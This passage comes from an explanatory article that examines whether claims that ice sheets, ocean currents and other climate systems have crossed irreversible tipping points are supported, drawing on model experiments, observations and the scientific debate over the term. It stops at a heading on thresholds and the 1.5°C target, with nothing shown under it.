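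Reed and colleagues (2024; published online in December 2023) simulated what followed, and ICCI's *Marine Ice Sheet Instability Triggered Rapid Retreat of Major West Antarctic Glacier* (2023) describes the result. Marine ice-sheet instability caused the glacier to retreat down an inland-sloping bed for about fifty years, with the heaviest losses in the last two decades. The glacier accounted for a third of West Antarctica's ice loss between the 1970s and the 1990s. The retreat ended in the 1990s, when the grounding line reached a new stable position nearly 40 kilometres inland.

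A scientist who understood all this in 1985 could have correctly declared that a self-amplifying change was under way and that the glacier would not return to its ridge. But declaring the glacier lost would have been wrong, because the retreat stopped at the next place where the bed could hold it. Irreversible retreat from one position to another is a much more limited change than the collapse of an ice sheet. Hill and colleagues describe a 2021 simulation in which Pine Island still had three tipping points to pass.

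The record that Rignot and colleagues published in 2014 began in 1992, about when the unstable episode ended, so the retreat they saw at Pine Island was probably a response to warm water more than a continuation of the instability. Bradley and colleagues point out that the glacier's present retreat cannot be purely self-sustaining, because its ice flow still rises and falls with ocean conditions.

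#### How much of the retreat was human-made

The warm water arrived in the 1940s, before human influence on the region's winds became detectable in the 1960s. Bradley and colleagues cite a 2023 reconstruction in which events of that size occurred tens to hundreds of times in the past 10,000 years, so the 1940s event was not very unusual. The ice seems to have recovered from the earlier ones. One plausible explanation is that natural variation started the retreat and human-caused changes in the winds then kept it from reversing.

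To measure the human share, the team simulated the glacier from 1750 with 14 different histories of natural ocean variability. They searched for model settings that reproduced the grounding line's position in 1930 and 2015 and the volume of ice in 2015. They then ran 140 simulations with all influences, and repeated them without the human-caused trend, without the 1940s event, and without either.

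The human-caused trend accounted for 18% of the retreat between 1930 and 2015, or 4.3 kilometres, and the 1940s event for 13%, or 3.2 kilometres. The glacier would have retreated a long way without either. The analysis left a 16% chance that human activity caused no trend in melting or a trend towards less of it.

The title of Bradley (2026), *Climate change has caused one-fifth of Pine Island glacier retreat*, states the result without conditions, though his article explains the main one. Nobody knows how much ice the glacier held before satellite observations began, so the team had to choose a starting volume. With the volume they chose, the model could match the observations only if the glacier had been losing ice since 1750. The paper itself calls the exact human contribution "highly uncertain".

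That early loss has two possible explanations. The starting volume may have been too large, in which case much of the simulated retreat is the loss of ice that never existed. Or the glacier may really have been shrinking before industrial warming, perhaps because it was still adjusting to the end of the last ice age, when the ice extended about 500 kilometres further out. The second explanation would undermine the assumption that West Antarctica was in balance in 1850. A return to the climate of 1850, which saved the glaciers in Reese and colleagues' runs, would then be less likely to save them.

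The share of the retreat attributable to people also depends on the date. In the simulations, the glacier soon settles on a rise in the bed near its present position, whether or not people have warmed the ocean, so the share is close to zero between about 2075 and 2100. After that, the glacier leaves the rise sooner in the runs with a human-caused trend. Under the simple assumption that the trend continues at the same rate, almost all the retreat by 2200 is attributable to people. Human influence matters here mainly because it shortens the time the glacier spends at each place where it settles.

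Pine Island Glacier left its ridge after a largely natural event, so the threshold it crossed then cannot be expressed as a level of global warming. To claim that warming has pushed the glacier past a tipping point requires evidence that warming was the cause, as well as evidence that the retreat is irreversible. For the retreat that has already happened, the evidence of irreversibility is considerably stronger than the evidence about the cause.

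### What the 2020 Greenland study measured

Greenland's ice mostly rests on land above sea level, and the process that could destroy it is the melt-elevation feedback. The best-known declaration that Greenland's ice sheet has passed a point of no return came from research on something other than this feedback.

In August 2020, Ohio State University announced that the Greenland ice sheet had passed "the point of no return". *Dynamic ice loss from the Greenland Ice Sheet driven by sustained glacier retreat* (King, Howat and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the announcement, used more than three decades of satellite data to track how fast Greenland's glaciers carry ice to the sea. For each kilometre the glaciers' fronts retreated, the ice behind them sped up by 4 to 5%. Widespread retreat between 2000 and 2005 raised the total flow from about 450 to about 500 billion tonnes a year, and snowfall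 did not increase to match. King and colleagues concluded that the ice sheet had switched to a state of sustained loss that would continue even if surface melting declined somewhat.

This important finding concerns only how much ice the sheet gains and loses each year. The study did not estimate a temperature threshold or simulate the melt-elevation feedback. An ice sheet that is losing mass can come back into balance at a smaller size, as glaciers thin and their fronts retreat from the sea. On its own, an extra flow of 50 billion tonnes a year would take about 50,000 years to drain an ice sheet that could raise sea level by seven metres.

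The finding comes closest to committed loss among the four senses, because it implies that Greenland will keep losing ice for some time even if warming stops. The study supports the claim that Greenland is committed to losing some ice, but most readers of "point of no return" would have understood that the whole ice sheet would be lost.

Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) addressed that larger claim in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*. They warmed two ice-sheet models to different peaks by 2100, then cooled them at different speeds to different final temperatures. The ice sheet was lost abruptly when long-term warming stayed above a threshold of 1.7 to 2.3°C. But even after a peak of 6°C or more, the modelled ice sheet avoided most of the loss if warming fell below 1.5°C within a few centuries. The theory predicts this kind of safe overshoot for a slow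 system, though the sea could still rise by several metres before the ice recovered.

*A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt* (Petrini, Scherrenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold higher still. In its ice-sheet model, Greenland kept about half its ice at 3.2°C of warming and lost nearly all of it at 3.4°C. That threshold is above the whole range of 0.8 to 3°C in the 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues. However, it applies to complete loss, and Greenland would still lose about half its ice at warming just below it.

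Warming is about 1.4°C, so none of these results implies that Greenland has tipped. The 2022 review's best estimate of the threshold was 1.5°C, but given the two later estimates, reaching that level will be weaker evidence that Greenland has passed its threshold than it would have been in 2022.

### The statements of November 2026

The warning from Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey was more specific about West Antarctica than the headlines were. Morrison reports that, according to the scientists, parts of the Amundsen Sea basin, including Thwaites and Pine Island, and the Ronne basin, on the other side of West Antarctica, may be past their thresholds. This means that warming may have exceeded the true thresholds for these areas, not that the ice there is already collapsing.

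The word "may" is cautious for Thwaites, which collapsed under a constant present-day climate in every simulation by Reese's and van den Akker's teams. The evidence is much weaker for the Ronne basin. The ice there retreated in Reese and colleagues' model, but the modelled ice was already thinning by 2015, while the real ice was not. The modelled grounding line also advanced again once the climate returned to that of 1850, even after 10,000 years. For Greenland, "may" is based on the lower part of a wide range of estimates.

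Michael Meredith of the British Antarctic Survey said that once icy regions pass their tipping points, "there's no rewind button". This is true of a glacier that has retreated past the critical place on its bed, but generally not of one that has only experienced too warm a climate. In simulations, Bochow and colleagues found that Greenland could recover after centuries of overshoot, and Reese and colleagues found that Thwaites could recover after three centuries. The distinction matters for the scientists' advice to keep any overshoot of 1.5°C short and then return to safe temperatures. Helen Millman of Exeter was more precise about the near-term aim, saying that after 1.5°C, "the next target must be 1.51°C – not 2°C".

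Australian scientists went further at COP31, that month's United Nations climate conference in Türkiye. Karen Palmer said that a multi-metre rise in sea level is now locked in, if not by 2100 then within the coming centuries, according to *What temperature overshoot means for Antarctica and the Southern Ocean* (Australian Antarctic Program Partnership, 2026). She was referring to total sea level, which also rises as the ocean warms and mountain glaciers melt. In the simulations that hold today's climate constant, Antarctica alone would not raise sea level by that much so soon. It added at most 8 centimetres by 2300 in Reese and colleagues' runs, and the two glaciers that van den Akker and colleagues modelled added a little over a metre after several centuries.

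#### Outside the range of the past 11,700 years

A paper published in *Science* on 12 November used a different kind of limit. Its first author, Su Bo, works at the Stockholm Resilience Centre and Beijing Normal University, according to *Global cryosphere is degrading faster and has crossed its safe boundary* (Liu, 2026). Su and colleagues asked whether the world's sea ice, snow cover, permafrost and land ice were still within their range during the Holocene, the mild period of the last 11,700 years in which civilisations developed.

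*Earth's Ice Has Crossed an Alarming Threshold* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that sea ice and snow cover have shrunk beyond their Holocene range, and that permafrost is 0.8°C warmer than the upper limit of its range. Land ice, nearly all of it in Antarctica and Greenland, is still within its Holocene range, but it would shrink well outside that range if today's climate persisted.

Xinhua's *Cryosphere decline exceeds safe planetary limits* (2026) kept this distinction, describing land ice as "on its way" out of safe conditions and the other three as having left them. Some accounts did not, including the online summary of Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Earth's frozen landscapes have been pushed beyond safe planetary limits* (2026), which listed land ice with the others as having "already crossed safe levels".

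A system can leave its Holocene range without tipping. It can shrink in proportion to warming, as Arctic summer sea ice has done, and still end up far outside its historical range. Leaving that range is a reason for concern whether or not feedbacks are driving the change, because the range describes conditions in which people are known to have thrived. Most of the November statements fit one of the four senses of "crossed", but the statement about the Holocene range needs its own category.

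| Statement in November 2026 | Sense of "crossed" | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Amundsen Sea basin may be past their thresholds | Threshold exceeded | Good for Thwaites, mixed for Pine Island |
| The Ronne basin may be past its threshold | Threshold exceeded | Weak |
| Greenland may be past its threshold | Threshold exceeded | Weak: recent estimates are higher than current warming |
| Multi-metre sea-level rise is locked in | Loss committed | Plausible over millennia, doubtful within a few centuries from Antarctica alone |
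| Sea ice, snow cover and permafrost have left their Holocene range | None of the four | Direct comparison with past conditions |
| Land ice will leave its Holocene range if today's climate persists | Loss committed, if warming only stops | Consistent with the West Antarctic simulations |

The *Science* paper's figure for land ice depends heavily on how Su and colleagues define "committed" loss. They count the loss that would happen if today's climate persisted, which leaves out any later cooling. Under the same definition, the committed loss of permafrost area is about four times as far beyond the Holocene range as the present loss. Lan Wang-Erlandsson, who co-wrote the paper, compared the frozen regions to a vehicle with "a long braking distance" and said that stopping it meant starting to brake now. Her comparison assumes that the loss can still be stopped. For Greenland it very probably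 can, but for Thwaites that depends on how much ice West Antarctica was already losing before anyone measured it.

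## Can irreversibility be confirmed while the change is under way?

Calling a loss irreversible means claiming that it would persist even if the forcing fell again. Börner and Dijkstra point out that only an actual reversal of the forcing can verify this. Nobody has yet reversed global warming, so the claim remains untested for ice sheets and ocean currents. Until then, scientists have to rely on substitutes such as models, statistical signs in observations, and the record of past climates.

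### Reversing the warming in models

The most direct substitute is to reverse the warming in a climate model. The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP) has research groups around the world do this in the same way, so that they can compare the results. Jones, Bossert and colleagues (2026), in *The TIPMIP Earth system model experiment protocol*, set out the steps:

1. Each model emits CO₂ at a constant rate, chosen to warm it by 2°C per century, roughly the pace of the past 50 years.
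2. When warming reaches 2°C, one branch of the run stops emitting and continues for 300 years. The main run goes on to 4°C, where a second branch does the same.
3. Fifty years into each of these holds, a further branch removes CO₂ as fast as the first phase added it, until the model is cooler than it was before industrialisation.
4. When the run that is cooling from 4°C gets back to 2°C, another branch stops the removal and holds there.

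The last step produces a second world at about 2°C, with a different history from the first. If the ocean or the forests end up in different states in the two worlds, the cause could be hysteresis, but it could also be delay, because a system with a lot of inertia looks different as temperatures rise and as they fall even if it has no threshold.

A simple calculation shows how misleading delay can be. Suppose a system eventually changes by one unit for each degree of warming F, and each year covers 1/m of the distance it still has to go:

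m · dx/dt = F − x

This system has no feedback and no second stable state, so it always returns eventually. The table shows it through the TIPMIP steps, assuming that the model cools as fast as it warmed. In both worlds, x should eventually settle at 2.

| Inertia m | x on first reaching 2°C | x on returning to 2°C | x after the first 300-year hold | x after the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.74 | 2.88 | 1.94 | 2.04 |
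| 1,000 years | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.10 |

A system with an inertia of 100 years has changed almost four times as much when warming returns to 2°C as it had when warming first reached that level, but the long holds remove nearly all of the difference. If the inertia is 1,000 years, most of the difference remains after three centuries. The protocol can therefore separate delay from hysteresis in sea ice and perhaps in ocean currents, but not in ice sheets. Jones and colleagues recommend longer runs for slow systems, and TIPMIP is planning experiments with separate ice-sheet models.

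The cooling phase is also unrealistic. Depending on the model, it requires removing 8 to 18 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while people currently emit about 11 billion. Jones and colleagues doubt that removal on this scale will ever be feasible, and suggest repeating the runs at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the rate. A system that recovers in the main experiment is reversible in principle, but its loss could still be committed under any cooling people could achieve. If a system fails to recover even at the main experiment's rate of removal, the case for committed loss is much stronger, provided the model is right.

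### Arctic summer sea ice

In September 2007, Arctic sea ice shrank to an area far below the previous record low, and some scientists suggested that it had passed a tipping point. This was reasonable, because the drop was steep and the feedback between open water and melting was well understood.

In 2011, Tietsche and colleagues tested whether summer sea ice could recover by removing all of it from a climate model and letting the model run. The ice typically recovered within about two years. The exposed ocean absorbed extra heat in summer but lost it to the air the following autumn and winter.

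That experiment disturbed the ice without changing the forcing. Börner and Dijkstra note that definitions of irreversibility mix up two tests. Some definitions depend on whether a system returns when the forcing is reversed, and others on how fast it recovers from a disturbance. A system could recover from a disturbance but fail to return when the forcing is reversed, for instance if the disturbance was too small to push it across the boundary between its two states.

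*Response of ice sheets, sea-ice and sea level in climate stabilisation* (Smith, Bilge and colleagues, 2026) used a British Earth system model to run an extended version of the TIPMIP experiment, with warming held at levels up to 5°C and CO₂ removed at half the rate of the original emissions. In the model, Arctic sea ice shrank in proportion to warming and stabilised soon after emissions stopped. As the model cooled, the ice grew back along roughly the same path. In the 5°C run, it regained about 2.5 million square kilometres before any CO₂ removal began.

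The 2007 suggestion that Arctic sea ice had passed a tipping point was based on a sudden change and a real feedback, while some later declarations have lacked one or both. But the suggestion lacked evidence that the feedback was stronger than the processes opposing it. Researchers could test this quickly because sea ice melts and refreezes every year. A comparable experiment on an ice sheet has to simulate thousands of years, and researchers cannot check most of the result against observations.

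In the same model, Antarctic sea ice kept shrinking after emissions stopped in every run above 1.5°C. In the two hottest runs, it began to recover only after 150 to 200 years, probably because the Southern Ocean was still releasing stored heat. A researcher who stopped those runs after a century could easily have wrongly concluded that the loss was irreversible.

### Disagreement and error in the models

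For the AMOC, the answer depends on the climate model. *Overshoot and (ir)reversibility to 2300 in two CO2-emissions driven Earth System models* (Smith, Ramme and colleagues, 2026) tested a German and a Norwegian model with the same emissions, which rise steeply until 2040 and then fall until people are removing large amounts of CO₂. In the German model, the AMOC weakened and recovered roughly in step with temperature. In the Norwegian model, it weakened much more, stayed weak for decades after warming peaked, and took more than a century to recover. It then became stronger than before and helped warm the planet by about 0.8°C in the late 22nd century.

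The researchers describe the Norwegian result as a lag, not true irreversibility. An observer in the simulated year 2100 would have found it hard to tell the two apart, because temperatures were already falling but the current was still weak. The researchers also cite simulations of a similar scenario in other models. In one of them, the AMOC kept weakening after the overshoot, much as it would in a collapse.

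A current can also look collapsed without having tipped. In the model used in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland Ice Sheet melt*, the AMOC became weak enough to meet common definitions of collapse. But it had weakened almost in proportion to warming and recovered promptly when the simulated climate cooled, so declaring a tipping point crossed from its strength alone would have been wrong.

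Other experiments do find two stable states. *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (2023) describes a run of 4,400 model years in which researchers slowly added fresh water to the North Atlantic and then removed it. The AMOC collapsed and later recovered, but only after the freshwater input had fallen about 400,000 cubic metres per second below the level at which it collapsed, a difference of about twice the flow of the Amazon. Once the recovery began, it was six times faster than the collapse. This is strong evidence of hysteresis in that model, but the experiment varied fresh water, so it doesn't show how far temperatures would have to fall for the AMOC to recover.

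Errors can bias such experiments in either direction. Jones and colleagues report a widespread suspicion that climate models are too stable, perhaps because their developers have, deliberately or not, favoured stable versions. In such a model, a system would recover when the real one would not. TIPMIP's main experiment requires only one run per model, which could miss a collapse that depends on chance, like those in two of the ten NASA runs. The experiment also leaves out deforestation, which is a major threat to the Amazon, and industrial haze, which has affected the Atlantic.

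The British model shows the opposite bias in West Antarctica. The modellers placed today's ice sheet, with Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers already retreating, in a pre-industrial climate, and the retreat continued. After 550 years without any warming, Antarctica had raised the sea by about 28 centimetres, more than in any of the runs with warming, where extra snowfall made up for some of the loss. Thwaites began to retreat faster after about 475 years in all the runs, whatever the temperature. Smith, Bilge and colleagues attribute this mainly to the starting conditions, so it is weak evidence that no amount of cooling could save the glacier.

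Ice loss can be irreversible without a tipping point, as in the British model of Greenland. When warming stopped in the model, the island kept losing ice at a steady rate, equivalent to 0.2 millimetres of sea level a year at 1.5°C and 2 millimetres at 5°C. Ending the loss caused by warming took about 100 years of CO₂ removal after a peak of 1.5°C, and about 200 after 3°C. Very little ice grew back even when the climate became cooler than before industrialisation, because melting can remove ice much faster than snowfall replaces it. Yet the researchers found no clear sign that the loss was speeding up by itself, or of a point beyond which cooling no longer helped. For people on low coasts, the sea-level rise is permanent with or without a tipping point, but in this model each tenth of a degree of avoided warming still reduces it.

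*First steps towards the realisation of the Tipping Point Modelling Intercomparison Project* (2026), a report from DKRZ, the German climate computing centre that hosts the data, says that all participating groups had finished TIPMIP's core simulations by April 2026. If a dozen models with different flaws agree on whether a system recovers, the result will deserve more trust than any single run. The models could still share a flaw, such as a missing process or a tendency towards stability.

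### Slower recovery as a warning

Observations can show whether a system is losing stability, even if they can't show how it would respond to later cooling. As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. In the equation dx/dt = r + x², where r is negative below the threshold, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√(−r), which falls to zero at the threshold.

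| Forcing r | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation between measurements one unit of time apart | Variance, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.35 units | 0.14 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.69 units | 0.37 | 2 |
| −0.01 | 3.5 units | 0.82 | 10 |

The weather constantly disturbs ocean currents, so researchers can study how fast a current recovers even though they can't disturb it themselves. If each disturbance lasts longer, one year's measurement resembles the next more closely, which raises the autocorrelation. The disturbances also accumulate, which increases the variance. Researchers look for both trends, called early-warning signals, in long records.

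These signals can't confirm that a system has crossed its threshold. A system at r = −0.01, safely below the threshold, rests at x = −0.1. A system in which r has jumped to +0.01 drifts past the same position on its way to collapse. At that position, small disturbances shrink at a rate of 0.2 in both systems, and in the second they keep shrinking until x reaches zero. Until then, the only difference is the slow drift, which weather could easily hide.

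In 2021, Boers and Rypdal found signs of slowing recovery in the central-western Greenland ice sheet. They used melt rates from three ice cores as an indirect measure of the ice sheet's height, and fitted a simple model with a tipping point to the results. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024), which Boers co-wrote, warns against treating the fitted tipping point as the real threshold, let alone turning it into a date. It is highly uncertain how well three cores represent the whole ice sheet.

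Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued on their current course. Press coverage gave the range as 2025 to 2095, according to beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025*. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen later found two coding errors in the file that produced the estimate and published updated code in the archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024). The journal then printed an *Author Correction* (2025), so the original range is no longer safe to quote.

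The larger problem is the method. Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland as a proxy for its strength. They assumed that the current follows the simple fold equation, that the forcing grows steadily, and that the disturbances are uncorrelated from one moment to the next. They then calculated the tipping date that would make the observed record most likely.

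Ben-Yami and colleagues tried the Ditlevsens' method and two others on 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip. The Ditlevsens' method still produced a tipping date every time. A second method, which extrapolates autocorrelation, produced one in about three-quarters of cases. The third, which allows for disturbances that become more persistent over time, produced one in about half, as chance alone would. All three methods assume that there is a tipping point ahead, so their results can't be evidence that one exists.

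Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the Ditlevsens' method to real temperatures. Depending on the data set, the predicted date ranged from this century to after the year 3000. With other indirect measures of the AMOC, it went beyond 4700. Part of the reason is that few ships measured sea temperatures in the 19th century, and each data set fills the gaps differently. In the data the Ditlevsens used, the gap-filling smooths the early years, so the variance rises over time even if the ocean hasn't changed. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for the uncertainties in the observations, the dates ranged from 2050 to infinity.

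This criticism weakens the predicted dates more than the evidence of lost stability. The slowing of recovery remains statistically significant across several indirect measures of the AMOC, although its size varies a lot. It suggests that the current has become less stable, but not that it will tip. The loss of stability might also be in the neighbouring Subpolar Gyre rather than the AMOC, because the temperatures come from there.

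### Past climates in which the forcing did reverse

The distant past provides a record of real warming followed by real cooling, which neither models nor recent measurements can provide. About 125,000 years ago, in the last warm period between ice ages, the world was roughly 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimates that the sea was probably 5 to 10 metres higher than today. Seawater expands as it warms, but not nearly enough to explain this rise, so Greenland and Antarctica must have lost a great deal of ice.

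This supports the simulations in which today's climate, if it lasted, would eventually destroy large parts of the ice sheets. It is weaker evidence about a temporary overshoot, because that warm period lasted thousands of years. Changes in the Earth's orbit had also strengthened summer sunlight in the far north, which melts more of Greenland's ice than the same global warming from CO₂ would.

The ice returned, so its loss was not permanent, but this happened as the planet headed into an ice age, a far greater cooling than anyone proposes. The record therefore can't show whether the ice would have come back at pre-industrial temperatures, or whether quickly returning to them would have stopped the loss halfway.

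The best evidence for the AMOC comes from ice ages, when ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) describes shifts in the current during these periods that changed Northern Hemisphere temperatures by 10 to 15°C within a decade. These shifts are good evidence that the AMOC can change state quickly and later change back, but they don't establish that it has two stable states in a climate like today's, or how long a modern collapse would last.

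### Testing whether a change has outrun its cause

Börner and Dijkstra propose a test that avoids the question of reversal. They define a tipping event as a lasting transition that is out of proportion to the forcing and that a self-amplifying feedback drives. To apply the definition, researchers first work out how the system would have behaved if it had only responded in proportion. The simplest such "null model" is a slightly more general form of the equation used above for a system with inertia:

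m · dx/dt = −(x − x*) + βF(t)

Here x* is the system's normal state, β is its sensitivity to the forcing F, and m is its inertia. Researchers estimate these three numbers from the period before the suspected tipping event. The residual is the size of the difference between what the model then predicts and what they observe.

Suppose that each degree of warming eventually weakens an ocean current by 2 million cubic metres per second, with an inertia of 40 years. After a sudden warming of one degree, the null model predicts a weakening of 1.3 million after 40 years and 1.8 million after 100. If the current has actually weakened by 1.3 million after 40 years and 5 million after 100, the residual grows from zero to 3.2 million, and the forcing and the usual response no longer explain the weakening.

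A growing residual isn't enough. The test has four requirements:

- The null model fits the system's behaviour before the transition.
- The same model keeps failing afterwards, but fits again once researchers give it a new normal state.
- A known self-amplifying feedback explains both the size and the speed of the departure.
- The new state lasts at least as long as the transition did.

Arctic sea ice after 2007 would have failed a test of persistence, as would a system that survives an overshoot. In Börner and Dijkstra's toy model, the residual also rises when the forcing passes the threshold only briefly, because the feedback amplifies the change, but it returns to zero as the system recovers. During the rise, a temporary overshoot can look like tipping, so Börner and Dijkstra say that scientists can monitor the residual as it grows but can establish tipping only in retrospect.

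#### The AMOC runs

Börner and Dijkstra tried the test on the Community Earth System Model. The AMOC can oscillate in this model, so they used a null model that allows for oscillations. They fitted it to a run with intermediate emissions, in which the AMOC weakened and recovered, but excluded the years from 2026 to 2200 from the fit. They then applied it to a run with very high emissions. The null model persistently underestimated the weakening in that run, and the residual exceeded 5 million cubic metres per second.

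The likely feedback involves salt. The AMOC carries salty water northward, and the salt helps the water sink. A weaker current brings less salt, so less water sinks and the current weakens further. Earlier work had shown that this process governs the AMOC's collapse in this model. After 2200, the current settled into a new, much weaker state, which lasted until the run ended in 2500. The transition took about 174 years, so the new state met the persistence requirement in 2374.

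The test classified these runs correctly, but it used data that scientists would not have for the real AMOC. The researchers fitted the null model to a second run in which the AMOC did not tip, using data from before and after the period in question. Scientists have no such comparison for the real AMOC, and only about two decades of continuous measurements. They would have to take the null model from a climate model, which would bring back the errors that the test was meant to avoid.

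The result can depend on the choice of null model. In a second set of four runs with more fresh water entering the ocean, a null model with swings lasting decades failed to separate the runs that tipped from those that didn't, while one with swings lasting centuries sorted all four correctly. More CO₂ weakens the current in one null model and strengthens it in the other, because in this climate model the direction of the effect depends on how fast CO₂ rises. Börner and Dijkstra acknowledge that a poor choice of null model can produce both false alarms and missed events.

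#### The price of waiting

The persistence requirement can delay confirmation by centuries for slow systems. If an ice sheet began to tip in 2000 and settled into a new state in 2300, nobody could confirm the event before 2600. Even Pine Island Glacier's unstable retreat, which took around 50 years and was identified about 30 years after it ended, would not qualify until the 2040s. The system must also respond roughly in proportion to the forcing both before and after the transition. If warming continues strongly throughout, that may never happen, in which case the test can't be applied.

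The requirement is still reasonable for its purpose, because without it an extreme decade would count as tipping. A stricter one might be needed. Börner and Dijkstra note that some systems swing slowly between states, and that a record shorter than the full cycle would make one swing look like a tipping event. The AMOC's ice-age shifts could look like tipping events to someone with only a few centuries of data.

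Passing the test would not establish that a change is irreversible, because the definition of tipping deliberately includes systems that change out of proportion to the forcing but recover when it falls. Conversely, cooling barely reverses Greenland's ice loss in the British model, although nothing suggests that the ice sheet tipped. Scientists who want to declare a change irreversible while it is under way therefore need a separate argument that it cannot be reversed, and for now that argument has to come mostly from models. They can make only conditional claims, for example that Thwaites Glacier will be lost if today's climate persists, according to models that reproduce its present losses.

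### The Subpolar Gyre

The Subpolar Gyre, a ring of currents south of Greenland, is the hardest case at present because a collapse could be fast and the evidence is thin. In winter its surface water cools, becomes denser and sinks, which draws in more warm, salty water from the south. If rain and meltwater make the surface too fresh, the sinking can stop. Less salt then arrives, so the surface stays fresh.

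According to Morrison, the scientists who warned in November 2026 that the gyre may have passed its tipping point expect a collapse to bring colder, stormier winters to north-western Europe, and say it could be a warning of a wider AMOC collapse. The 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold at 1.8°C, with a range of 1.1 to 3.8°C. Warming of 1.4°C is near the bottom of that range. The same kind of invented distribution that gave reefs a 93% chance gives the gyre about 5%. The real chance could be higher if newer studies justify a lower threshold, but on the 2022 figures, "may" expresses a much lower probability for the gyre than for Thwaites.

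Ben-Yami and colleagues note that the gyre collapses under future warming in only some models, but that these are among the best at reproducing how the water there is layered. Simply counting the models that show a collapse would therefore understate the danger.

Observations are hard to interpret because sea temperatures south of Greenland are used as evidence about both the AMOC and the subpolar gyre. The sea there has cooled while almost everywhere else has warmed, and many scientists attribute this to a weakening AMOC, though changes in the atmosphere also contribute. Researchers have found that these temperatures are recovering more slowly from fluctuations, which could mean that either the AMOC or the gyre is losing stability. To tell the two apart, Ben-Yami and colleagues recommend adding measures of the AMOC that don't depend on the gyre's surface temperature.

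The gyre does have one advantage as a test case, which is that the 2022 review estimated its collapse would take only about ten years, with a range of 5 to 50. If the sinking began to fail in 2027 and the change took ten years, Börner and Dijkstra's test could confirm it in 2047. The North Atlantic's natural swings also last for decades, so researchers would need a null model to tell a collapse from an unusually long cold spell. They still wouldn't know whether the gyre would recover in a cooler world unless people had begun to cool the planet.

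## Does tipping-point language inform or mislead?

Scientists can so far make only conditional claims about irreversible loss in ice sheets and ocean currents, and the phrase "tipping point" leaves out the conditions. Some researchers think the phrase does more harm than good. In a critique published online in December 2024, Kopp and colleagues argue that it has no clear definition, that the urgency it conveys does not produce action, and that the thresholds are too uncertain for setting climate targets. Tim Lenton, who led the Exeter report, rejects the critique. Both sides predict how audiences will respond to talk of tipping points, but the few experiments so far have found small effects or none.

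### One term for different kinds of change

Researchers now write about tipping points in the AMOC, the price of clean energy, social cohesion and food waste. Kopp and colleagues doubt that such a broad concept can yield much insight, and they object to it even when it is applied only to the climate. A tipping point in the sense Malcolm Gladwell popularised is both abrupt and self-sustaining, but many climate examples lack one or both traits. They propose describing abruptness, self-amplifying feedback and irreversibility separately. The first two rows of the table follow their examples, and the last two apply the same method to the evidence on reefs and the Subpolar Gyre.

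| System | Abrupt on a human timescale | Self-amplifying | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arctic summer sea ice | No | No, on balance | No |
| Warm-water coral reefs | Yes, in severe heatwaves | On some reefs, but unproven worldwide | Possibly for centuries |
| Subpolar Gyre | Yes, within about ten years | Yes, in the models where it collapses | Unknown |

The separate labels are more useful to anyone who has to prepare. A port authority has centuries to respond to the loss of an ice sheet, but a farming ministry might have ten years to respond to a collapse of the gyre.

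Kopp and colleagues also object to the word "point" because it implies a single threshold. If there were one, two worlds with identical emissions would have the same outcome, even if scientists didn't know where the threshold was. In the NASA simulations, the AMOC shut down in some runs but not in others, so Kopp and colleagues conclude that the current could have more than one stable state without having a critical level of warming.

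Lenton told the environmental news site Grist by email that the paper misrepresented the work he and others had done to clarify the term, and could leave readers with the false impression that tipping points don't exist. His first objection has some merit. The 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, which Lenton co-wrote, defined the term and used that definition to remove Arctic summer sea ice from the list. But the Exeter report, which came out after the critique, still uses the term in two senses. His second objection mostly doesn't apply, since Kopp and colleagues call many of these phenomena important and worth studying. Kopp told Grist that tipping points are "a choice" of framing, not an inherent property of the world. An ice sheet could collapse irreversibly whatever term scientists used for it.

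The exchange continued in 2025, when Smith, Milkoreit, Geels and Lenton published *Advancing science, policy and action in tipping points research* in the same journal as the critique, and Kopp, Gilmore and Shwom wrote a second article, *Climate change will surprise us, but so-called 'tipping points' may lead us astray*. Börner and Dijkstra cite both of Kopp's papers and Shaw and Stevens's *The other climate crisis* (2025) when they describe the concern that scientists overuse an ambiguous concept of limited application. They share some of that concern, and warn that tipping theory could fall out of favor, as catastrophe theory did, if nobody clarifies it.

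Börner and Dijkstra also give the best reason for keeping the concept. Once a change drives itself, people can no longer control it by controlling the forcing alone, and forecasts that assume a proportional response will understate the risk. They focus on feedback rather than abruptness or irreversibility, which is close to what Kopp and colleagues recommend. Börner and Dijkstra's definition also allows chance to tip a system, so the split between the NASA runs is evidence against a single critical temperature but not against tipping.

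For the public, Kopp and colleagues suggest the phrase "potential surprises", already used in a US government climate assessment, for outcomes with a large impact and an unknown likelihood. The IPCC's nearest category is "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, which includes some whose probability nobody knows well, so a reader could easily mistake "unknown" for "small". "Potential surprises" avoids that mistake but suits some cases badly. Scientists have predicted the loss of coral reefs for decades, so it would hardly be a surprise. The phrase also doesn't suggest feedback. Kopp and colleagues question how "tipping point" affects audiences, and it is equally unclear whether "potential surprises" works any better.

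### Uncertain thresholds and the 1.5°C target

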